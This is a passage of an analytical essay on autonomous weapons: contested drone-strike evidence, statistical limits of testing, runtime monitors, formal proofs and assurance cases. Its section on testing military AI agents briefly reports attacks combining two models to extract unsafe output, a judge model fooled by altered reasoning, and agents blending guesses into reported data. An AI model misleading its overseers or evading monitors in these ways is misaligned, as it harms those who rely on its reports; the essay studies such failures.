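In one such report, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones. But the first known V2Us without modems appeared later, so an operator could have been directing these seven.

Footage can also mislead. The maker of Russia's Lancet drone said it had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which seemed to show that the software steered itself in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied video of one such strike thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

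The best-documented case so far is an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that operators had programmed a Molniya drone to fly to the station and choose its exact target there, probably propane tanks. It hit a wall and exploded. Investigators found no antennas on the drones used in such attacks, but found small Nvidia computers. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so they could view its stored terrain images and code that they said showed which targets it had learned to recognise.

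Ukrainian officials supplied most of this evidence. Reporters photographed computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from those attacks have been reported.

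If the account is right, people chose the petrol station before launch, and the machine chose only what to hit within it. They had time to decide, and they sent an explosive drone to a place where civilians buy fuel. Asking them to confirm the propane tank might not have saved anyone. A working video link could have let a willing operator see people running and turn the drone away.

### What happened in Libya

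The 2021 UN report on Libya is now mainly of historical interest. It described a 2020 offensive in which forces allied with the Tripoli government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the key passage, which states that crewless combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted these troops down. The passage adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

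The report is therefore evidence that the weapons had an autonomous mode, but it does not establish that anyone used that mode in a particular attack, or that a Kargu-2 killed anybody while in it. The report mentions significant casualties, but piloted drones, rockets and heavy guns took part in the same offensive. STM, the manufacturer, disputes the report but had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes, according to ICRC's *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023).

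Libya is also a poor example of an army that had to use autonomy because of jamming. In the passage, the side with the Kargu-2s did the jamming, which disabled Haftar's drones.

### Which tasks leave enough time

People can't realistically confirm each target in close defence against fast missiles and large swarms, but they can still decide when to activate the weapon, which sector it covers and when to stop it. A single slow drone detected at 2 km leaves 48 seconds for a decision, so the need for automatic fire against missiles and swarms doesn't justify it against every drone.

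Planned strikes usually leave plenty of time for a human decision. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, told an interviewer that before each mission he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages with satellite images, radar data and a minute-by-minute schedule. The target may be more than 1,250 km away, but a refinery doesn't move, so a person can choose it before launch. If the radio link fails on the way, the operator can no longer cancel the strike.

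Attacks near the front fall between these cases. When a pilot can see the target from outside the jammed area, the pilot can still choose it and let terminal guidance steer the drone the rest of the way. A human may not be able to decide when the drone must find a mobile target after launch, such as a rocket launcher hidden far behind the front, in a place where no affordable link works. The army must then let the drone choose, pay for a better link or give up the attack, and giving up may allow the launcher to fire again.

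Some people call human confirmation impossible when they mean that it takes too many staff or puts pilots in danger. One strike by a small piloted drone can occupy three to six people, according to CSIS, and Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets. These are reasons to automate the flying, but not to automate the choice of targets.

Better records could settle much of this. For close defence, armies would need to measure how long trained operators take to decide under realistic pressure, how many targets arrive at once, and how much time passes between detection and the last chance to fire. For attacks, flight logs could show whether drones usually lose contact before or after the pilot chooses a target. Terminal guidance solves most of the problem if contact is usually lost after that choice, but if it is usually lost before, the case for letting drones choose targets is stronger.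 An army could then test that case by randomly assigning similar missions to cable-controlled, terminally guided and fully autonomous drones, and counting the wrong targets as well as the hits. Ukraine may already have some of this data, since its Delta battlefield software collects live video from drones.

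## Whether testing can show that an autonomous system is safe to field

An army that wants a drone to choose its own targets needs to know how often the drone will choose wrongly. Trials provide the most direct evidence, but they can establish a very low failure rate only if testers run thousands of them in conditions like those the drone will face in war. Testers cannot do this for most autonomous weapons. They can still find faults, compare a machine with a human crew, and support narrower claims about how a weapon behaves in stated conditions.

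### How much a clean record shows

Suppose testers send the drone that hunts rocket launchers on 100 trial missions and it never attacks the wrong object. A drone that fails on average once in 50 missions would still have a 13 per cent chance of achieving this. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually find the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

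| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 6 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials required in the last row to about 47,000. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the count, strictly speaking, starts again from zero.

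A rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially demanding, since an army that flew 1,000 missions a month would expect a wrong attack about every ten months. For rarer events, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers.

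Weaker claims need far fewer trials. If human crews pick the wrong target 5 times in 100, sixty trials without an error in the same conditions are enough to show that the machine probably does better. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends human benchmarks of this kind, but notes that suitable standards do not always exist. It also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence. This can reduce the number of trials needed, but only if the earlier evidence is good.

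### Why war breaks the assumptions

The rule of three requires independent trials. If testers fly 300 missions in one week over the same desert range, against the same three decoy trucks, the result is closer to one trial repeated 300 times than to 300 independent ones. Failures in use are not independent either. Drones with the same software have the same flaws, so an error that affects one may affect the whole fleet on the same day.

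The trials must also represent actual use. The Department of Defense lists dozens of conditions that might matter, including sun angle, snow, vegetation, pedestrians, wildlife, friendly units and enemy actions. Twelve such conditions with six possible values each produce more than two billion combinations, and the department estimates the realistic total at billions to trillions.

The main obstacle is that testers do not know how often each combination will occur, because they do not know where the next war will be or what it will look like. If they knew these frequencies, they could test a random sample despite the large number of combinations, just as a polling company can estimate a whole country's opinions from a thousand people chosen at random. Without them, testers can design trials so that every pair of values appears at least once, which takes fewer than a hundred trials in the twelve-condition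 example. This finds faults efficiently, but it can miss a failure that requires low sun, fresh snow and a fire engine all at once, and it does not show how often any failure will happen.

An enemy will also deliberately make failures more common. Suppose a classifier fails on one natural scene in 10,000 because of an unusual pattern of shadows. If the enemy discovers this and paints the pattern on every lorry, the failure becomes routine. The testers' estimate of one in 10,000 may still have been accurate for the conditions they tested.

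Data on real targets are scarce too. Testers need many images of enemy equipment in varied conditions, which the enemy tries to keep them from getting. If developers train a classifier on the few images they have and testers then use similar ones, the score will overstate how well the classifier would perform in the field. Government testers may also lack access to a vendor's data.

Finally, systems keep changing after they are tested, and some receive new software weekly or even daily. At ten trials a day, testers could complete 70 between weekly updates, enough to support a failure rate below about 4 per cent. Older results can count towards the new version if engineers can show that the update did not change critical functions, and the guidebook recommends separating critical code from the rest. This approach works when the update adds a new map display, but does not help much when engineers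 retrain the classifier itself.

Soldiers change how they use a weapon as well as its software. The American GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was built for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. People who put an ordinary bomb to a new use supply the judgment that the task needs, but testers have to establish whether an autonomous weapon can perform the new task.

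### What the Pentagon's testers find difficult

Testers need to know what counts as correct behaviour before they run a trial. The Department of Defense gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while picking up a tool. If they write that the arm must not touch objects and must grasp the tool, the requirements contradict each other, because the tool is also an object. If they list the objects to avoid, the arm will eventually encounter one that isn't on the list. They may settle for a vague general requirement, which nobody can test.

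A weapon's requirements raise the same problem, with higher stakes. If the requirement is "attack enemy launchers", a tester cannot tell from it whether the drone should strike a launcher that is burning, abandoned or parked beside an ambulance. A human crew would decide such cases without noticing that the requirement left them open.

Opaque components can also pass tests for the wrong reason. The guidebook describes a vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but has learned to stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red. It would pass every test in which stop signs were the only objects of that shade. Testers would find the mistake only if they thought to show it something else of the same colour.

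Some systems may also keep learning after they enter service. In another of the department's examples, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could include most of the ground on its next mission. Test results for such a machine describe only how it behaved at the time of the test. It may even lose skills it needs rarely but urgently, because everyday experience gradually replaces its original training. The guidebook notes that this kind of learning is not yet widespread, and an army can avoid the problem by freezing the software before launch.

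### What the recommended methods can add

Testers can run more trials by using simulation. They can put the drone's actual software through thousands of virtual missions, fly a sample of the same missions live, and compare the results. The Department of Defense wants them to compare the variation as well as the averages, correct the simulator where it is wrong, and repeat the process. The department uses simulation to complement live trials, never to replace them, because virtual sensors and surroundings leave out some of the irregularities of real ones.

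If the simulator agrees with reality in all 100 missions that testers fly, the rule of three implies that it might still be wrong about as many as 3 per cent of situations. Not every discrepancy would cause a wrong attack, but with so few live checks, a million virtual missions without a failure could not by themselves show that the failure rate is as low as 1 in 10,000.

The engineer Mary Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that developers of self-driving cars discovered hidden failures only by testing on real roads, and that relying on simulation alone for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. She calls on governments to build physical test ranges for AI. She prefers strict testing to an outright ban on AI in weapons, although she considers generative AI highly unsuitable for them.

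Other methods are designed to find failures instead of estimating how common they are. In *boundary search*, software varies the simulated conditions until the system's behaviour changes sharply. It might find the distance at which the drone can no longer tell launchers from fire engines, and testers can then fly live missions near that distance. In *adversarial testing*, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. Both methods are a better use of a limited budget than repeating easy missions. However, the testers choose difficult cases, so the proportion that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in war. Adversarial testing is also limited to the tricks the team thinks of.

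Testers can find some dangers without running a trial. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts start from the losses people want to prevent and map which person or component controls what. They then ask how each command could cause harm if it came too early or too late, lasted too long, or never came. The guidebook reports a 2023 case study in which a team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had completed its mandatory safety reviews. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between the human and the machine, and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. This is good evidence that the usual reviews miss safety problems, though the quality of the analysis depends heavily on the analysts.

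The guidebook's most promising idea for fielding decisions is *task-based certification*, in which a system qualifies for one task at a time, as a trainee pilot does. Officials might certify the drone to attack launchers in open desert by day, and later add woodland or night missions as evidence accumulates. Narrower conditions are easier to sample, which makes the statistics more manageable. A Phalanx gun on a warship already benefits from narrow conditions, because its surroundings and targets vary little. But a commander in difficulty may still send a drone certified only for desert into a forest.

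Programmes can also plot failures over time and project when a system will be good enough. The department warns that most models used for these projections do not account for changes in the environment. A steady fall in failures on an American test range may therefore be weak evidence of how the system will perform in the first week of a war. For this reason the department wants testing to continue after fielding, so the first soldiers to use a weapon also provide some of the evidence about it.

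### Testing AI agents in military command

These difficulties are greater for AI agents. When the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, it promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine what rigorous testing can mean for such systems. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 mainly American, British and NATO documents and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for agents.

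| What testers usually assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Builds its own sequence of steps, so similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| They know what information the system will receive | Chooses its sources while it runs |
| The system has a fixed set of connections | May gain new tools or helper agents after certification |
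| Repeated trials are independent | Carries early variations into later steps, and memories into later runs |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Changes its behaviour as its memory grows, with no new software version |
| The objective stays the same | Reorders and reinterprets its goals as events unfold |
| The behaviour of the parts predicts the behaviour of the whole | Passes text to other agents, which may misread it or spread its errors |
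| A person can supervise | May act too fast or too opaquely for a person to step in |

In one of the paper's examples, an agent that helps allocate forces proposes two moves. The first shifts a maintenance unit between two support areas. The second shifts the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack starts. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might check only the harmless one. In another example, an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch to the next. Over time it mixes its own guesses with what the sensors reported. Nobody has updated the software, so nothing prompts a new test, but the officer taking over can no longer tell which contacts the sensors reported.

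Richard and colleagues argue that the weak point is the reasoning from test results to the claim they are meant to support. Testers can set a clear requirement and collect accurate results but still have no good reason to expect the agent to behave the same way in use. Testing the parts separately is especially unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

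One proposed remedy is to replace the broad claim that an agent is safe with ten narrower ones. For example, an agent might be trusted only for a particular role in stated circumstances. Testers would examine every step it took to reach an answer, since an acceptable plan can rest on an invalid step. They would also run the same task repeatedly from the same starting memory to measure normal variation, and investigate any behaviour outside that range. Another claim covers automatic checks on high-consequence actions before the agent carries them out.

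Some of this evidence can come only from use, so the paper treats permission to field an agent as a decision that officials must keep renewing. They would set conditions under which the evidence expires and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. One way to detect change is to run a frozen copy of the certified agent on a sample of live inputs and compare its behaviour with that of the agent in service.

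The analysis is persuasive about memory and self-chosen inputs, because those problems follow from how the software works. It is less conclusive about how badly current testing fails. Richard and colleagues studied public documents and interviewed a dozen experts they already knew. They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Several of the proposed tools are also immature. Using one AI model to judge another's work would save labour, but in one study they cite, altering only an agent's written reasoning made a judge up to 90 per cent more likely to approve bad work. They also mostly leave out human supervision, on which the Pentagon's assurances partly rest.

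Their criticism applies to software that might direct hundreds of drones with frozen image classifiers. It applies only partly to the drones themselves, which have no long-term memory and do not choose their sources.

### What has gone wrong in trials

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to show its leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters. DroneXL (2025) reports that BlackSea Technologies built the moving boat and its rival Saronic built the stalled one. Weeks earlier, in a separate test, the captain of a support boat ended up in the water during an accident with a BlackSea craft under tow. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes the problems to software faults,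 communication failures and human error.

Stopping is often a sensible response to a fault, but a stationary boat is a hazard to anything approaching at speed. Testers who tried each company's boat alone might never have seen the problem. The collision is a simple physical example of what Richard and colleagues say about agents, that testing the parts does not establish how they will behave together.

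Calculating a failure rate from the two accidents would require the number of uneventful runs. The accidents do not prove recklessness, since trials are meant to find faults before a war. But these boats failed at basic seamanship in friendly waters, with no enemy interfering. A navy would want that problem solved before relying on similar boats to pick targets.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes, in incidents involving AI models' cyber capabilities. A test of a capable agent needs its own safety measures because the agent may be able to affect things outside the test.

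### How many autonomous systems anyone has certified

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 24 per cent of the systems in its survey had gone through certification. This figure supports few conclusions, because only 41 people answered the question and it represents about ten systems. The 41 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true proportion could plausibly lie between 14 and 39 per cent.

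The survey dates from April to June 2019 and covers many industries, not only defence. Only 12 per cent of the autonomous components used machine learning, so the results describe an earlier generation of technology. "Certification" could mean meeting a company's internal standard, and a research prototype may not need certification. A more useful finding is that 18 of 32 respondents said they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions. The sample is small, but it suggests that some developers tested their systems without treating autonomy as a separate problem.

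### Who is left to do the testing

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's main independent check on weapons trials. The armed services run most of the trials, and the office reviews their plans for major programmes and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after embarrassing failures such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by POGO, a group that monitors government waste. The defence secretary cancelled the gun two years later, after poor results in further tests.

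In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, Military Times (2025) reported. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. He argued that these functions slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops, and MeriTalk quotes him as saying the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

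These reasons have some merit, because the services already test their own weapons and a second layer of review can duplicate work and delay better equipment. But a service that has spent years on a weapon has an interest in good test results. Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts to the Pentagon's test office might speed up fielding at the risk of losing independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). In October 2025 two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025).

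The best evidence on the effects comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes, as Hegseth intended, but had also reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Legis1, summarising the GAO's findings, adds that a halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that the office's 2025 oversight list had 173 programmes, nearly four for every person allowed under the new limit. According to POGO, the office has dropped 99 programmes from its list since the cuts, including the army's new rifle.

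The requested two-thirds cut to the office's budget would leave it with even less capacity. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Trials of this kind are the hardest to design and require specialists in machine learning and statistics as well as people who understand the weapons. If Congress assigns the work without paying for the staff, the office will have to rely largely on results from the services and manufacturers, with little ability to check them.

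## Whether built-in limits can contain failures that tests miss

Because testers cannot run enough trials to rule out rare failures, engineers also build in limits that apply whatever the main software does. A drone that mistakes a fire engine for a rocket launcher can do less harm if it cannot leave an empty valley, cannot attack after twenty minutes and carries only one warhead. Such limits work well when a simple device can detect that the weapon is about to break them, but no simple device can determine whether a person is a lawful target.

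### How runtime assurance works

*Runtime assurance* pairs a complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simple monitor and a trusted backup. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, credits the pattern to work that the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a cycle that repeats for as long as the vehicle operates:

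1. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action such as a turn.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the vehicle, and whether the backup could still keep it within the limit afterwards.
3. If the backup could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If not, the backup takes over with a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. It hands control back once the danger has passed.

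The monitor must step in while the vehicle still has room to stop or turn before the limit. If a car can brake at *a* metres per second squared and a wall is *d* metres away, its highest safe speed is √(2*ad*). With braking of 8 metres per second squared and a wall 50 metres away, that is about 28 metres a second, or 100 km/h. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn. At 100 km/h in a 45-degree bank, it needs about 80 metres to turn away from a boundary straight ahead. Its monitor must start the turn at least that far inside the boundary, and further in to allow for wind and navigation errors.

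The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can make the controller more complex, or replace it, without verifying the monitor again. This helps with software that changes every week, because the limit still holds for a version that nobody has had time to test fully. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. The monitor also adds parts that can fail and gives hackers more to attack. The Department of Defense notes that engineers can struggle to define the safe boundary when it depends on many variables.

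### The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over from the pilot, who was the complex controller in this case. It rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

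Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. According to the page, flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Before the system was fielded, the laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560 recoveries under the test conditions. The US Navy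 now plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

Counting rescues takes some judgment. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents between 2016 and 2021 that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, considers only the one in Alaska definite. The Arizona rescue is harder to dispute because the Air Force released a video of it.

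The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. Pilots can turn the system off or choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying. Limits on weapons will face the same pressure, since a commander whose drones keep abandoning good attacks has a reason to widen the limits or disable them.

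Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy problem, because the ground does not move, the air force has maps of it, and climbing is nearly always the right response.

### What a formal proof covers

Engineers can also check a simple monitor more thoroughly than trials allow. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property in every situation its model allows. Suppose a drone's firing logic depends on four yes-or-no questions: whether a person has armed it, whether it is inside the permitted area, whether time remains, and whether it still has a warhead. The answers can combine in 16 ways. A model checker, a program that follows every possible sequence of changes between these combinations, can confirm that the drone never fires unless all four answers are yes. It might find a fault that trials would probably miss, such as time running out between the last check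 and the attack. For larger designs, engineers can build a proof with theorem-proving software.

The proof applies to a model of the drone. It assumes, for example, that the drone correctly determines whether it is inside the permitted area. If the navigation system is wrong by 300 metres, the drone can attack outside that area even though its logic works exactly as proved. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees become invalid when a real system deviates significantly from its model. Engineers can allow for some deviation, such as winds of up to 15 metres a second, but the proof then does not cover a wind of 20. The requirements they prove may also be incomplete. If nobody wrote a requirement about ceasefires, a drone can attack during one without breaking any rule in the proof.

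*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for it, expressed them formally, and checked them with proofs and monitors. The monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced, but some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limitations of the physical hardware.

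Image classifiers are even harder to verify. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, write that formal verification scales badly to large learned models, and that safety requirements concern objects and their relationships, not pixels. Researchers can prove narrow facts about smaller networks, such as that slightly brightening a particular image will not change its label, but they cannot prove that a classifier recognises rocket launchers. Such a proof would need a mathematical definition of which pixel patterns show a rocket launcher, and nobody can write one.

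### Limits fitted to weapons

Most monitors for autonomous vehicles protect against collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends monitoring to whole journeys by checking that a command will not take a car into a restricted region or use up its remaining budget. Limits on where a weapon may go and how long it may operate can work the same way.

| Limit | What the weapon must detect | What the limit prevents | What can still go wrong |
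|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | Its own position | Attacks on a town next to the search area | It attacks the wrong object inside the area |
| Time window | The time since activation | Attacks long after the commander assessed the area | Civilians arrive within the window |
| Target class | What the object is | Attacks on other kinds of object, if recognition works | It mislabels a lorry as a launcher |
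| Number of shots | How often it has fired | Repeated attacks after a first mistake | The first attack is wrong |
| Abort command | A signal from the operator | An attack that a supervisor sees going wrong | The link fails, or the supervisor notices too late |
| Default when the link fails | The time since the last signal | Attacks without supervision, if the default is to break off | Jamming ends a justified mission |

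Confining a drone to a small area helps even if its classifier is worse than the tests suggested. Suppose the software mistakes 1 civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher, the errors are independent, and the drone attacks the first match it finds. If the area contains five lorries and no real launcher, the chance of a wrong attack is about 2.5 per cent. With 500 lorries, it is about 92 per cent. If unfamiliar weather raises the error rate to 1 in 20, the chance with only five lorries rises to 23 per cent, so a small area does not make a bad classifier safe. With no lorries, the chance of hitting one is zero whatever the error rate, which is a good argument for the ICRC's proposal to allow such weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

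A limit on shots protects less well against errors that many drones share. Two hundred drones with one warhead each and the same software could make the same mistake 200 times. The army could launch them in small batches and check the results before sending more, though this would be slower and give the enemy time to react.

States and campaigners often ask for a way to stop a weapon after launch, but an abort command works only while the communications link does, so what the weapon does when it loses the link matters just as much. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal, which is the right choice for that job. An attack drone that breaks off when it loses its link spares bystanders but lets anyone with a jammer end the mission, while one that carries on can't be called back. A reasonable compromise is to let the drone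 finish attacking a target that a person has already selected but not choose a new one. The Pentagon's 2012 directive set that rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms.

Runtime assurance also needs a safe backup action. Not attacking is usually a safe backup for an attack drone, but a gun defending a ship from a missile has none, because the missile will hit the ship if the gun stops firing.

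### The 2007 gun accident in South Africa

In October 2007, a computerised 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured more than a dozen during an exercise at Lohatla. An army spokesman said the gun appeared to have jammed and then opened fire uncontrollably.

The cause is disputed. The army suspected a mechanical problem from the start, and the defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence artillery in the 1990s, told the news site ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers had put a steel pole on each side of the gun, with a rope between them, to keep it from swinging, he said, but the gun knocked the poles down.

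Neither account suggests that the gun identified the soldiers as targets, although commentators often cite the accident as an early case of a robot weapon killing people. The accident is better evidence about physical limits. The gun fired where soldiers were standing, so whatever should have kept its barrels pointing in a safe direction was missing or failed. A strong enough steel stop would have blocked the barrels whether the fault lay in the software, a gear or the crew's handling. An electrical cut-out, which naval guns use to avoid hitting their own ship, is more flexible but can fail together with the sensor or wiring it relies on. Neither device needs to recognise a soldier, because it only has to respond to the direction of the barrel.

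### What a simple monitor cannot check

A monitor can check whether a drone is inside a box on the map using the drone's position and some arithmetic, and engineers can verify both separately from the software that picks targets. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on conduct and sometimes motive. A monitor that could judge this reliably would have to be at least as capable as the targeting software and would be just as hard to verify. Engineers who had one would use it to choose the targets in the first place. Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" has the same weakness.

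Engineers can add a second classifier and require the two to agree. If each wrongly accepts 1 civilian lorry in 100, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1 in 10,000. But classifiers that learned from similar images tend to make the same mistakes, so the combined rate could stay close to 1 in 100. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends runtime assurance to perception, favours different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A camera and a radar, for example, are less likely to be wrong about the same lorry. Using both makes errors rarer but does not give the weapon a verified limit.

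Zheng and colleagues point out that perception errors carry over into the monitors' picture of the surroundings. They want perception software to report "unknown" when it is too uncertain. A weapon could then break off its attack, but a classifier that is confidently wrong would not trigger that response.

Some facts about targets are simple enough to check. A ship's gun can measure the speed and heading of an incoming object, and Harpy can compare a radar signal with its library. A monitor can also forbid attacks within 300 metres of listed hospitals, or on any object less than six metres long. Such rules will block some lawful attacks and will not protect a new field hospital that has not yet been listed. They are still useful because engineers can verify them without solving the problem of target recognition.

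### "Compliance by design" in American combat drones

Some American companies say they can build the law of armed conflict into a drone's software. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) examines this idea, focusing on the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force asked for nearly $1 billion in April 2026 to buy the first batch. Mako describes software features that include controls for a human supervisor, explanations of the software's recommendations, runtime monitors, and records that legal reviewers can inspect.

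The Air Force owns the common interface that connects mission software to the aircraft. In February, a Collins Aerospace program used it to fly a General Atomics jet for four hours, carrying out high-level commands from a person on the ground. In April, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' programs during a three-hour flight. These are useful engineering results, but as Mako describes them, neither flight tested whether the software could distinguish a lawful target from an unlawful one.

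Mako argues that runtime assurance gives developers a concrete way to meet legal expectations of predictability and control. This is true of where and when an aircraft operates, but the monitors that companies are building may do nothing to limit what it targets. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, describes a monitor from Shield AI that sits between the company's Hivemind software and the flight controls. In an August 2025 test, Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain and the monitor intervened to prevent a crash. In a November test of collision avoidance, an aircraft caught between other traffic and terrain escaped by turning left and climbing. According to Logan, the monitor only ensures that Hivemind's commands do not endanger the flight, so a drone equipped with it could still fly safely to the wrong target.

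The records are the more convincing part of compliance by design. Simulation logs and flight data in a common format would let the government compare suppliers and would help lawyers judge whether a weapon behaves predictably. Mako acknowledges that proprietary algorithms restrict what reviewers can see, that jamming makes validation harder, and that frequent updates make the records hard to keep current. He also accepts that operators may rely too much on the software's recommendations. The software can make legal review easier, but the term "compliance" overstates what it does.

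### How an assurance case joins the evidence

An assurance case shows how much of the evidence comes from tests, from proofs, and from limits on use. The Department of Defense recommends starting with a broad claim about the system, breaking it into narrower claims, and linking each to evidence. Developers should also list "defeaters", facts that would undermine a claim, and answer them.

For the drone that hunts rocket launchers, the main claim might be: "In open desert by day, the drone will attack only inside the commander's area and will attack a wrong object on fewer than 1 mission in 200." A short version of the case could look like this:

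| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks only inside the area | The monitor blocks any attack outside it, with a margin for navigation error | A proof of the monitor's logic, and flights with deliberate faults | The navigation error exceeds the margin |
| It cannot attack after the time limit | A separate clock disarms the warhead | A proof of the disarming logic, and bench tests of the clock | The clock and the main computer share a power supply that fails |
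| It rarely attacks a wrong object | The trials represent the missions it will fly | 600 varied missions without a wrong attack | The enemy uses a decoy that the testers never tried |
| The area is no busier than the test range | The commander checks before launch | Recent reconnaissance | Refugees arrive after the check |

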